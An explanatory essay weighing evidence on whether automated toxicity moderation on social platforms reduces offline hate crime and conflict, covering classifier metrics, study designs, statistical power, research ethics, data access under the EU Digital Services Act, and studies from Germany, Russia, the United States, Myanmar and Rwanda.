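# Does automated toxicity moderation reduce real-world conflict? The evidence and how to judge it

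## What toxicity moderation does and what reducing conflict would mean

Content moderation means screening what people post on an online platform and deciding what to do with posts that break the platform's rules. On large platforms, software does most of the screening. To detect hate, it relies mainly on a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how likely people are to find a text abusive, hateful or threatening. If the score is high enough, the platform may hide the post, delete it or suspend its author.

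Laws in Germany, Britain and the European Union hold platforms responsible for the content that circulates on them, and *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) links the growth of moderation partly to studies in which hateful posts led to violence offline. If those studies are right, online hate can add to violence, but they don't show whether deleting some of it reduces violence or only reduces the amount of text that a platform's classifier flags.

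### One post's way through the system

Suppose someone comments under a local news story that the neighbours should drive a refugee family out of town. A classifier such as Perspective, a free tool that Google's Jigsaw unit released in 2017, scores the comment's toxicity from 0 to 1 within moments. Toxicity here means rudeness or disrespect of the kind that makes people leave a conversation. This broad definition easily covers an insult to a referee, but it may not cover a politely worded argument for expelling a minority.

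The score affects a post only if the platform acts on it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post on Facebook or Instagram is hate speech and a separate system that determines whether to delete it, rank it lower or send it to a human reviewer. The decision depends on a threshold, the score above which the platform acts. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, set its threshold at 0.70 on the Perspective scale in a trial that Grüning and Katsaros describe in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026).

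A platform can also use several thresholds at once. Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, wrote in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that the company kept a high threshold for automatic removal and reduced the distribution of posts its systems were less sure about. A platform that works this way might remove the comment about the refugee family if it scored 0.95, move it down the feed at 0.75 and leave it in place at 0.40 (these scores are illustrative).

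Filtering means hiding a post or ranking it lower without deleting it or telling its author. Removal often comes with a notice, and sometimes with a penalty. Meta, for example, counts strikes against accounts, and it told the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, that severe strikes limit access to live video and advertising. The harshest penalty is deplatforming, which removes an account, group or community from the platform. Whether the author is told matters for any claim about behaviour, because someone who never learns that the platform hid a comment has no reason to write the next one differently, while someone who gets a notice may be deterred or infuriated.

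Human reviewers handle the cases that the software cannot settle. Meta ranks these cases by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Users can also bring posts into the system by reporting them, but if the software can analyse a reported post, it may decide without human review.

The mix of software and people has changed a lot in two years. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) disclosed that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. The company raised its thresholds and began to wait for user reports before acting on less severe violations. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) then announced a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", with people still writing the policies and making the final decision on appeals against account loss. By June 2026, large language models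 had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026).

Meta reports that its moderation models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays employees' complaints that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English. An average over all languages and rules could hide that weakness, and conflicts often involve languages for which platforms have the least data. A study of Facebook in 2018 or 2021 concerns a different system from the one people use today.

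### Recall, precision, prevalence and proactive rate

Recall is the share of all hateful posts that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag more posts, both hateful and harmless, which raises recall and usually lowers precision.

Because hateful posts are rare, even a classifier with a low false-positive rate can flag more non-hateful posts than hateful ones. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, based on 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 that trained native speakers had labeled. At that rate, a classifier that finds 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 2,320 of the 2,900 hateful tweets in a million, along with 9,971 that are not hateful, for a precision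 of about 19%. On the real tweets, they found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. The scores did rank hateful tweets near the top, so Tonneau and colleagues recommend using the classifier to choose what human reviewers read.

Prevalence is the share of either posts or views that are hateful, so any figure needs to specify which. The 0.29% above is a share of posts. Facebook uses views, so under its sampling method (Facebook, 2019), a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post seen once. Rosen gave a prevalence of 0.05% in 2021, or five views in every 10,000. Because the two figures measure different things, they don't show that Twitter was six times as hateful as Facebook.

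Error rates also need careful reading because they depend on which posts are counted. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted in one quarter of 2025, while Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% on Facebook. Both can be true because the first figure is a share of hundreds of billions of posts, nearly all of them innocuous, while the second covers only the posts on which Meta acted. Neither figure is specific to hate speech.

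To show that their systems work, platforms have most often cited the proactive rate, which is the share of posts they acted on that they found before any user reported them. Facebook said it acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2020 and found about 95% of them proactively (Culliford, *Facebook estimates hate speech seen in 1 out of 1000 views*, Reuters). The rate leaves out hateful posts that Facebook never acted on, so it doesn't mean that Facebook caught 95% of the hate speech. Two invented platforms, which act only on hateful posts, illustrate the difference.

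| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts in total | 600 | 10,000 |
| Posts the platform acted on | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, found before a user report | 475 | 475 |
| Proactive rate | 95% | 95% |
| Share of hateful posts acted on | 83% | 5% |
| Hateful posts left alone | 100 | 9,500 |

The proactive rate is calculated without the total number of hateful posts, so it doesn't show how many the platform missed. It can even improve while moderation gets worse. If Platform B's users stopped reporting posts, the platform would not act on the 25 it had learned about from them. Its proactive rate would rise to 100%, but it would take no action on 9,525 hateful posts.

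Platform B is realistic. In documents that former employee Frances Haugen made public, Facebook's own researchers estimated that the company acted on only around three to five percent of hate speech, according to Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*. Facebook disputed the documents' picture of the company, and Rosen argued for judging it by prevalence, which reflects filtering as well as removal. But he conceded that the proactive rate, by then over 97%, "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The rate also leaves out how long a post took to detect and how many people saw it in the meantime, according to *Proactive rate*, the Meta page that defines the measure.

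### From a score to an attack

For moderation to prevent an attack, several things have to happen in order. The system has to catch the post early enough to lower exposure, meaning how often people see hateful posts. The lower exposure then has to change would-be readers' attitudes toward the group under attack, their sense of what is acceptable to do to it, or their ability to organize. Finally, that change has to reach somebody who would otherwise have taken part in violence.

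Moderation probably affects attitudes, norms and organization differently. If hatred builds up over hundreds of posts, deleting a few of them will do little. But if a post gives the address and time of an attack planned for that night, removing it within the first hour might prevent the attack without changing anyone's mind.

Any effect moderation has on violence tends to be smaller than its effect on exposure to hate. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which a classifier ranks tweets and human reviewers check the highest-ranked. Using early engagement with a tweet as a stand-in for views, they estimated that the number of moderators Twitter reported having could prevent 24.5% of exposure to hate, averaged over six languages. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that exposure to online hate is necessary for one attack in ten, and that those attacks fall in proportion to exposure.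 Moderation would then prevent about 2.5% of all attacks, a worthwhile reduction but one that would be very hard to detect in a year of crime figures. The assumption of proportionality is also a guess. Attacks may fall by less if the people most ready to attack seek out hateful material and find it anyway, or by more if a few widely shared posts cause most of the harm and moderators catch them.

The chain breaks most obviously when the system misses the post. Of the hateful tweets in the 2022 sample, 80% were still online five months later, and violent ones were no more likely to be gone than the rest. Acting late is nearly as bad. In an earlier Nextdoor trial in 2022, the company could filter a comment only after a member had reported it. Grüning and Katsaros found that this filtering cut views of offensive comments by just 12%, most likely because people had already read many of them.

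Even prompt removal can fail if the removed speech or users move somewhere less moderated, which is called displacement. Meta (2026) wrote of its own work against organized abuse that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". Its example was scam compounds in Southeast Asia, whose operators have a financial reason to start again elsewhere. Someone who casually posts slurs may not bother to move, but a committed organizer probably would, and organizers matter more for violence.

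Moderation could also increase conflict, since a suspended user may take the suspension as proof of persecution and become more hostile even as the number of hateful posts falls. Mistaken removals are another risk. Rosen acknowledged that classifiers can mistake posts that describe or condemn hate for hateful ones. If a platform silences the targets of abuse along with the abusers, the targets may be less able to warn one another.

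Soldiers who act on orders don't need to be persuaded by posts in a news feed, which complicates any claim about Facebook's part in the army's attacks on the Rohingya in Myanmar or in the war in northern Ethiopia. Propaganda may still contribute by recruiting civilians or making the public tolerate what the army does, but moderation could then affect only the violence that depends on that recruitment or tolerance.

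Counter-speech means replies or messages meant to discourage hate without removing it. Because the hateful post stays up, counter-speech can only help by changing what the post's author and readers think or consider acceptable.

### Less hateful text, less hostility, less violence

Claims that moderation "reduces harm" often run together three outcomes that need separate measurements.

Hateful text is the easiest to count. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reported a watchdog's finding that targeted expressions of hate in comments aimed at American politicians rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after Meta eased its moderation in 2025. The comments, which included racist, sexist and homophobic slurs, are bad enough in themselves, but counting them does not show how many attacks took place. When the platform's own classifier produces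 the count, measured hate can also fall without any drop in actual hate if users switch to code words that the classifier does not recognize.

Hostility between groups is how people feel about each other and how they are prepared to treat each other, and researchers mostly measure it with surveys. Studies of party politics usually measure affective polarization, which is dislike of people on the other political side, generally rated on a feeling scale from 0 to 100. A shift of a few points on that scale between Democrats and Republicans may be weak evidence about relations between ethnic groups in a country close to civil war.

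Violence means attacks on people or their property. Researchers count these attacks from police files, press reports or the records of monitoring groups, all of which miss attacks that nobody reported.

The three can change independently. Closing a group in which people plan arson could reduce violence without changing any member's opinions. A measure that makes the average user slightly friendlier may have no effect on the few dozen people in a region who are willing to burn down a house, and a survey of ordinary users would hardly reflect any change in them.

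### Two ways of making the comparison

A fall in any outcome after a platform tightens its rules is weak evidence that the new rules caused it, because the outcome might have fallen anyway. A randomized trial addresses this problem by assigning people or places to a treatment by chance. The Nextdoor trial that began in November 2023 randomly assigned members either to have posts scoring 0.70 or more hidden from their newsfeed or to see everything, and the researchers then compared 50,000 members from each group. Groups that large are unlikely to differ much at the start, so a clear difference later is very probably due to the filter. Such a trial cannot easily measure the filter's effect on peace in a town where filtered and unfiltered users live next door to each other, so researchers would have to randomly assign whole towns to measure that.

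Laws such as Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which obliged large platforms to remove illegal hate speech, apply to the whole country rather than to randomly chosen places, so researchers can't study their effects with a randomized experiment. They can instead use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a more affected group with the change in a less affected one. If attacks fell from 50 to 40 a year in towns where many people use Facebook, and from 30 to 26 in towns where few do, the estimated effect of the law would be 6 fewer attacks a year (a drop of 10 minus a drop of 4). This estimate assumes that, without the law, attacks would have changed by the same amount in both sets of towns. Researchers can check whether the two sets moved together in earlier years, which would make the assumption more believable but wouldn't prove it. If the towns with many Facebook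 users also hired more police that year, the estimate would wrongly attribute the effect of the extra police to the law.

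## Choosing an outcome, a comparison and a sample large enough

An evaluator who decides what to measure after seeing the data can nearly always find an apparent success. If moderation has no effect and a study tests 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to show an effect. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance, and preferably publish, what to count, what to compare it with and how many attacks the comparison needs.

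### What to count

An attack enters police hate-crime records only if a victim or witness reports it, an officer records it as a crime, and somebody decides that prejudice motivated it. A new law can change any of these steps without changing the number of attacks. Suppose attacks fall from 1,000 to 900 a year after a law against online hate, but publicity about the law raises the share of victims who go to the police from 40% to 50%. Recorded attacks would rise from 400 to 450. They could also fall when actual attacks had not, for example if victims lost trust in the police or officers stopped asking about motive.

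If reporting changes by the same proportion everywhere, comparing percentage changes between towns cancels out the change in reporting. The comparison can mislead if reporting changes most in the towns where Facebook use is highest, because an evaluator would look for the effect of moderation in those same towns.

Some official hate crime totals mix online and offline offences. Germany's figures for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe include online hate speech, so a law that leads people to report more posts could raise the total even if offline offences stayed the same. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) compares Germany with other countries to study Germany's Network Enforcement Act. To avoid this problem, it uses the German Interior Ministry's count of violent hate crimes and leaves out countries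 that changed their way of measuring hate crime after the law.

Civil society groups keep their own lists of incidents. The same study compared German municipalities using a list of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents that the Amadeu Antonio Foundation and the refugee organization Pro Asyl compiled for January 2016 to December 2019 (elsewhere the paper gives the period as 2016 to 2020). About three-quarters of the information came from police data released through parliamentary requests, so the list isn't an independent check on police figures. Lists like this also depend on a group's staff, local contacts and press coverage. If newspapers stop reporting minor attacks such as broken windows, the count can fall even though the attacks continue.

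The mix of attacks in the total also matters. Of the 10,080 incidents, 7,814 were property damage to refugee homes, 1,693 were assaults and 153 were arson. Another 72 took place during anti-refugee protests, and 348 were suspected cases still under investigation. The total could fall by 5% through a drop in property damage alone, with no fewer people hurt.

In countries at war, police records may be useless or may not exist. Researchers then often turn to conflict-event databases such as ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), whose staff gather reports from news media, local monitors and other organizations, then code each event by date, place, type and the groups involved. An event can be a single beating or a massacre, so the number of events may fall while the number of deaths rises. Coverage also depends on who can get information out. A government that shuts down the internet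 during an offensive may make a region look calmer than it is. Moderation can cause a similar error. If a platform deletes videos of attacks because they are violent, monitors who rely on such videos may record fewer attacks.

Surveys can pick up hostility that never turns into a crime. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly household survey, asked the same people in 2016 and 2018 whether refugees were good for the economy, the culture and their own neighbourhood, and whether they had donated or volunteered to help. But people may hide their views from an interviewer, and a law that punishes hateful posts could make them more careful without making them less hostile. The average can also improve because the angriest respondents drop out. Surveys that ask people whether they have been attacked capture crimes that victims never reported, but if one respondent in 1,000 was attacked in the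 past year, a survey of 10,000 people will find only about ten victims.

Users' reports to a platform are a poor substitute for any of these. Meta must make it easier to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram within four months, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (30 November 2026). Users in the EU will reach the reporting tools in two clicks instead of 11 to 20 (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026). Easier reporting will probably increase the number of reports even if people post no more hate than before, and it may also lower Meta's proactive rate.

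### What to compare

Randomizing users works well for outcomes that concern one person, such as what someone posts or how they feel about another group, and the Nextdoor trials did this. It works less well for attacks, which often involve several people. If five friends would attack a refugee shelter after any one of them read a certain false rumour about its residents, a trial that filters the rumour for a random half of users has a 1 in 32 chance of filtering it for all five. Otherwise, at least one of them can still see the rumour and tell the rest.

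The evaluator also could not easily assign the attack to either the filtered or the unfiltered group. The five friends probably come from both, and the people in the shelter may not use the platform at all. If the filter prevented the attack, it would protect everyone in the shelter, whichever group they were in, so a comparison between users would show no benefit. Such a comparison could miss much of moderation's effect. Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimated that the German law's effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, which suggests that the law worked partly by making attacks harder to coordinate.

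Randomizing whole districts solves most of these problems. The platform would filter more strictly for everyone in half of the districts, and researchers would count every attack in each district, whoever committed it and whoever the victim was. But posts and attackers both travel between districts. If people in districts with the usual filter forward the rumour to friends in districts with the stricter one, the difference in attacks between the two groups shrinks. Using larger districts reduces this leakage but leaves fewer districts to compare.

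A staggered rollout can provide a comparison without a formal trial. If a platform launches a classifier in one language in March and in another in September, speakers of the second language serve as the comparison group for six months. But a company has good reason to start where violence is worst. Violence that has just spiked often subsides by itself, and the decline would be wrongly attributed to the classifier. Randomizing the order avoids this bias, although with only two or three languages, a ceasefire in one area could still outweigh any effect of the classifier. Using early groups as controls for later ones can also mislead researchers. If the benefit is still growing in the early groups, the classifier may look useless or even harmful where it has just launched.

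A difference-in-differences study of a national law needs a measure of how exposed each place was to the targeted content before the law. Jiménez Durán and colleagues used the home towns of 34,389 people who had interacted with the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. They tested whether attacks fell more in municipalities with more of these users per resident. Such municipalities may differ in other ways, so the researchers also controlled for votes for the party, refugee numbers and general Facebook use. Even with more controls, this method can't detect any effect that the law had equally everywhere, because it only measures differences between places.

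Before-and-after comparisons are especially risky because events offline can drive hate online, as *A Survey of Online Hate Speech through the Causal Lens* (2021) points out. A terrorist attack might set off both hateful posts and revenge attacks. If a platform tightened its rules at the peak, both would probably fall as the anger passed, even if the new rules had no effect.

### How many attacks a study needs

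The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For a trial with two equal arms that counts attacks, the number needed depends on r, the attack rate in the treated arm divided by the rate in the control arm:

events needed in the control arm = 7.84 × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)²

The formula follows from how much counts vary by chance. If attacks occur independently, and E are expected in the control arm and rE in the treated arm, the logarithm of the ratio between the two counts has a variance of about 1/E + 1/(rE), or (1 + 1/r)/E. Its standard error is the square root of that. To be significant at the 5% level, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the estimate to be significant in 80% of trials, the true value must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.8 in all. Setting ln r equal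 to 2.8 standard errors, squaring both sides and solving for E gives the formula, since 2.8² is 7.84.

| Fall in attacks | Attacks needed in the control arm | Attacks in both arms together | Difference between the arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 350 | 640 | 70 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 2,830 | 150 |
| 5% | 6,100 | 11,900 | 300 |
| 1% | 156,000 | 310,000 | 1,600 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of attacks needed to detect it. Even if researchers had randomly divided all of Germany in two, the 10,080 incidents recorded there over four years would have let them detect a fall of about 5.5%, but nothing much smaller. To detect a 1% fall, they would have needed more than 120 years of attacks at the same rate. For arson alone, with 153 cases, the smallest fall they could reliably have detected is about 40%.

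The German law's estimated effect was a 1% reduction in incidents for each standard deviation of exposure to far-right Facebook use. The table doesn't apply directly to this estimate because it is a slope across 4,466 municipalities, not a difference between two arms. Anyone judging the estimate should still ask how 10,080 incidents could yield such a precise figure.

The numbers in the table are too low for most real studies because attacks cluster. Four attacks in a row by the same gang provide about as much information as one. If all attacks came in runs of four, a trial would need 1,400 attacks in the control arm to detect a 20% fall, instead of 350. Districts also have lasting differences in their attack rates. If the standard deviation of attack rates across districts is half the average rate, a trial needs about 80 districts in each arm to detect a 20% fall, however many attacks each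 district records. Comparing each district with its own past can reduce that number a lot if the differences between districts are stable.

A study that is too small can miss a real effect or exaggerate it. If moderation truly reduced attacks by 5%, a trial with 350 attacks in its control arm would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting the fall, so a finding of "no significant effect" would mean very little. Any significant fall it did find would have to be at least 14%, nearly three times the true figure.

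This arithmetic is why randomized trials of moderation usually measure posts or attitudes. Every participant can provide data on those, but hardly any commit an attack. A trial needs about 1,570 people in each arm to detect a difference of 2 points on a 100-point feeling scale, if answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. Attacks require far larger samples. Germany, with about 83 million people, had roughly three recorded anti-refugee incidents a year for every 100,000 residents, so a group of 50,000, the size of each group in the Nextdoor comparison, would have one or two a year on average. To detect a 20% fall within a year, a trial would need nearly 12 million residents in each arm, before any allowance for clustering. Few organizations other than a large platform or a government could run it.

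### Withholding moderation from people at risk

A trial of that kind would also raise a hard ethical problem. The last column of the table shows roughly how many more attacks would occur in the control arm than in the treated arm. If the filter reduced attacks by 20%, detecting the effect would require about 70 attacks that filtering could have prevented. A smaller reduction would require more, about 300 for a reduction of 5%. Many of the victims would never have joined the platform, let alone agreed to take part in an experiment.

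Such a trial can still be justified if nobody knows whether stricter filtering helps, because the control group is then not clearly worse off. Filtering could also do harm by deleting warnings that people under attack send to each other. Platforms already moderate some languages far less than others, but researchers learn little from this because the neglected languages differ in so many other ways. When a company has too few reviewers to cover every region, choosing regions at random is at least as fair as choosing them by revenue.

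That argument doesn't justify withholding existing protection. A platform that finds a post giving the time and place of a planned attack should remove it everywhere, whatever the trial's design. A trial is much easier to defend if it keeps current moderation in place and adds a stricter filter to regions in random order until all of them have it. An independent board could stop the trial early if people in one arm were clearly suffering more, and local organizations could help decide which posts are too dangerous to include in the trial. Keeping current moderation makes an effect harder to detect, because adding a filter to it will probably reduce attacks less than introducing moderation where there was none. If the expected fall shrinks from 20% to 5%, the trial would have to record 17 times as many attacks.

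### What data researchers can get

Outsiders who want to evaluate moderation without running a trial need to know which posts a platform removed, when it removed them, and how many people in each place had already seen them. Grüning and Katsaros note that platforms release removal data only in aggregate. Outsiders can't match a national quarterly total to attacks in particular towns.

Researchers' access to social media data has become worse since the German study. Jiménez Durán and colleagues collected 811,332 tweets about refugees through Twitter's interface for academics. Twitter, now X, withdrew free access for researchers in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Even the old Twitter archive contained only tweets that had not been deleted. A fall in its average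 toxicity could mean that people wrote fewer hateful tweets or that Twitter deleted more of them.

The main legal route to better data is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It applies to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. The Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Article 40(12) covers public data and has been in force since 2023. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, which could include a platform's records of the posts it flagged. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) reports that the detailed rules for non-public data date from July 2025 and that the application portal opened in October 2025.

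National regulators had received 49 applications for access to non-public data by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By 16 September they had approved none, according to Bruns's notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

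In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. The team asked for data on political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and the company's internal enforcement guidelines. Ireland's regulator, which handles TikTok because the company's EU base is there, rejected the request in February 2026 on five of seven criteria. Among other things, the team had not justified its choice of data and time frames in enough detail, and its documents proving the researchers' status were in the wrong language. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise treating an application as a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers and security officers from the start.

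Applicants find it harder to justify a request when they can't see what data a platform holds. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns's notes describe these as "highly superficial so far". The EU regulation on EUR-Lex lets researchers request data that a catalogue leaves out. For public data, *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that platforms reject requests by reading Article 40(12) narrowly, and that the data they supply differs from what ordinary users see.

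Article 40 is also limited by geography. It serves research on systemic risks in the EU, which may include assessing whether a platform's countermeasures work, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*. A study of removals and attacks in German towns should qualify, even if the researchers work outside the EU. A study of Myanmar or Ethiopia probably wouldn't, unless it could show a risk within the EU.

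Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' A/B tests, the randomized trials that companies run on new features. Tests of stricter thresholds could show how much a filter reduces exposure without a new trial. But a test that randomizes individual users would miss most of the filter's effect on violence that groups organize.

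## Checking that online hate adds to violence

Moderation can prevent an attack only if online hate would have helped cause it. A rise in both hateful posts and attacks doesn't show that the posts helped cause the attacks, because online hate often increases after protests, elections and other offline events, as Lupu, Sear and colleagues found in *Offline events and online hate* (2023). Better studies use chance events that gave some places more social media than others or temporarily cut off access.

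Online hate could add to violence through persuasion (changing readers' attitudes), signalling (making hatred seem acceptable) or coordination (helping would-be attackers find each other and make plans).

### Refugee posts and attacks in Germany

Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, followed 4,466 German municipalities for 111 weeks from January 2015. Both economists later worked on the study of Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which used the same list of anti-refugee incidents. The 2019 paper used an earlier part of that list, with 3,335 entries. To measure how heated the national mood was each week, they counted posts containing the word "refugee" on the AfD's Facebook page, where the party set no explicit rules against racist comments. As in the later study, they measured local exposure by the share of residents who had been active on that page.

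If Facebook helps turn hatred into attacks, attacks should rise most in weeks with many hateful posts and in towns with many users of the AfD's Facebook page, and they did. For two cities one standard deviation apart in AfD page users, as Bochum and Hannover roughly are, attacks rose more in the city with more users between a week with few hateful posts and one with many. The extra rise was 35% of the average attack rate, which is not the share of attacks that Facebook caused. Adding all 29 of the study's controls shrank the estimate by nearly a quarter.

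Several checks suggest that the pattern comes from Facebook use, not just local politics. Once Müller and Schwarz accounted for page users, towns with more AfD voters had no extra rise in attacks in heated weeks. Posts on the same page about Muslims or the European Union didn't predict attacks on refugees. The pattern held when they measured Facebook use by activity on Nutella's German page. It weakened in weeks when the European football championship, the Brexit vote or Trump's election took up public attention, although the championship may have reduced attacks because potential attackers were watching it.

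The count of posts measures how much people wrote about refugees, not how toxic the posts were. In their 2021 published version, Müller and Schwarz also found that right-wing posts had narrower and more loaded content than news reports, but such posts can still fall below a platform's toxicity threshold. So even if the whole effect is real, a toxicity classifier could prevent only part of it.

### When Facebook or the internet went down

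Müller and Schwarz then used internet and Facebook outages to test whether posts only reflected attacks that would have happened anyway. If so, losing access to Facebook would reduce the posts but not the attacks. They identified 313 cases of severe internet trouble in a municipality in a given week, and eight major Facebook outages across Germany. Attack rates were about 70% lower during the local internet outages and about 40% lower in weeks with a Facebook outage. During both kinds of outage, towns with many users of the AfD's Facebook page no longer had an extra rise in attacks when posts about refugees increased.

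The internet outage test relies on very few attacks. The 3,335 incidents come to about one for every 150 municipality-weeks, so 313 outages would normally coincide with about two attacks. A 70% fall means one or two fewer. To check for luck, Müller and Schwarz generated 500 random sets of outages, and the real outages gave a stronger result than 97% of them. That makes chance a less likely explanation, but two attacks are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably. The link between posts and attacks also disappeared in towns with little Facebook use, which is odd if Facebook was the main channel.

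The Facebook test draws on more attacks, since Germany had about 30 a week, or some 240 in eight weeks. But eight weeks is a small sample, and bad weather or a lull in the news could have made several of them quieter. Comparing towns with more and fewer page users in the same week deals with this problem. In that comparison, the estimated effect of the real outages was larger than 95% of the estimates for invented ones, which is a borderline result. Facebook outages also tend to last only hours, so it is hard to see how they could prevent 40% of a week's attacks.

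The outages make it more likely that Facebook contributed to the violence, but they are weak evidence of how much it contributed. *Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) raises another problem, which is timing. A wave of posts might lead a group to burn down a shelter in March that it would otherwise have burned down in May. That would raise the count for March but not the total for the year.

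### Social networks in Russian cities and American counties

To avoid the timing problem, Bursztyn and colleagues counted hate crimes in 625 Russian cities from 2007 to 2015. They studied VK, Russia's equivalent of Facebook, which Pavel Durov launched in 2006 while a student at Saint Petersburg State University. At first, people could join only by invitation through a student forum, so most early users were fellow students, who then brought in friends and relatives back home. Cities that happened to send more students to the university while Durov was there therefore gained more VK users. The researchers used only this accidental variation in VK use, and they controlled for how many students each city had sent a few years earlier and later.

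A 10% increase in VK use raised hate crime by 21.7% in the cities where Rodina, a nationalist party, had received its highest vote share in 2003, but had no effect where Rodina had done worst. The researchers found no consistent average effect across all cities, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one. The effect was stronger for crimes with several perpetrators, as one would expect if VK helped attackers find each other. The researchers found no comparable increase for 2004 to 2006, before VK could have affected hate crime.

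In 2018, they also surveyed 4,447 people in 124 cities, using a method that conceals whether any one respondent admitted to prejudice. Half of the respondents saw four harmless statements, and the other half saw the same four plus "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities". Everyone reported only how many statements they agreed with, so the difference between the two averages gives the share who agreed with the fifth. By this measure, 38% were hostile, against 33% who said so when asked directly. In cities with more VK use, more people were hostile but more of them hid it, so an ordinary survey would have missed the increase.

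The estimated effects are so large that they are hard to believe. They imply that 10% more VK users make another 9.5% of the population hostile, and they come from a survey with a median of 39 respondents per city. The direction of the effects is more credible. But Bursztyn and colleagues estimated the effect of more people using a social network, not of more hateful posts on it. If VK contributed mainly by introducing nationalists to each other, deleting their worst posts might change little.

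Müller and Schwarz used a similar accident to study the United States in *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (2023). Twitter gained many early users at the South by Southwest festival in 2007, and some counties had more of these users than others. The paper found that counties with more Twitter use had a sizeable increase in anti-Muslim hate crimes after the 2016 presidential primaries. *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"* (Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the main results and put the increase at 32% for each standard deviation of Twitter use. It checked the calculations but not the assumption that the festival's early adopters affected hate crime only through Twitter.

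Donald Trump's tweets about Muslims also predicted hate crimes over the following days. But the tweets also predicted more mentions of Muslims on cable news, and television would have carried Trump's views even if Twitter had removed his account. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, the American effect, much like the Russian one, came from places that already had nationalist groups.

More social media does not always mean more violence. In *When Facebook Is the Internet*, Tähtinen used mobile phone coverage in Myanmar as a stand-in for Facebook access and found no link with ethnic conflict, apart from suggestive evidence of one in the Rohingya crisis. In a 2021 draft, Tähtinen had found that access reduced conflict on average.

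### Hate radio in Rwanda

Evidence about propaganda and mass killing is older than social media. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. Hills blocked its signal in some villages and not in others. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used these differences to estimate how the broadcasts changed participation in the killing, measured by prosecutions for genocide violence. By this estimate, the station was responsible for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the overall violence.

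Broadcasts also increased militia violence in neighbouring villages, and this spillover was larger than the direct effect on villages with reception. In a 2012 version of the study, Yanagizawa-Drott offered coordination as one explanation, since joining a mob is less risky for someone who knows that the neighbours have heard the same call. A simple comparison of villages with and without reception would have missed most of the militia violence the station caused. Trials of moderation that compare individual users can miss spillovers in the same way.

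The political scientist Scott Straus objects that such messages matter only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* finds this plausible and points out that the radio estimate can't disprove it. Every village in the comparison was in a country where soldiers and militias were already killing people. The 10% therefore can't be applied to a country at peace, where the same broadcasts might have led to no killings.

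Critics have also questioned whether reception is a good proxy for listening. If few villagers owned radios or tuned in to RTLM, the difference between villages might come from something else that varies with the terrain, such as how easily militias could reach them. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate would then be too high. Even if the estimate is right, about 90% of the violence would have happened without the station. A government or an army could have silenced RTLM by destroying one transmitter network, whereas online hate comes from thousands of accounts.

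### Blocking everything

Some governments respond to riots by blocking social media or the whole internet. Sri Lanka blocked Facebook and WhatsApp in March 2018, during anti-Muslim riots around the city of Kandy, and again after the Easter bombings of April 2019. Such blocks are a very crude test of whether removing online speech reduces violence. If the riots die down after a block, they might have done so anyway, which is also a problem when a classifier is rolled out first where violence is worst. If the riots spread, the government may have imposed the block because it correctly expected them to. Some people also get around a block with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country.

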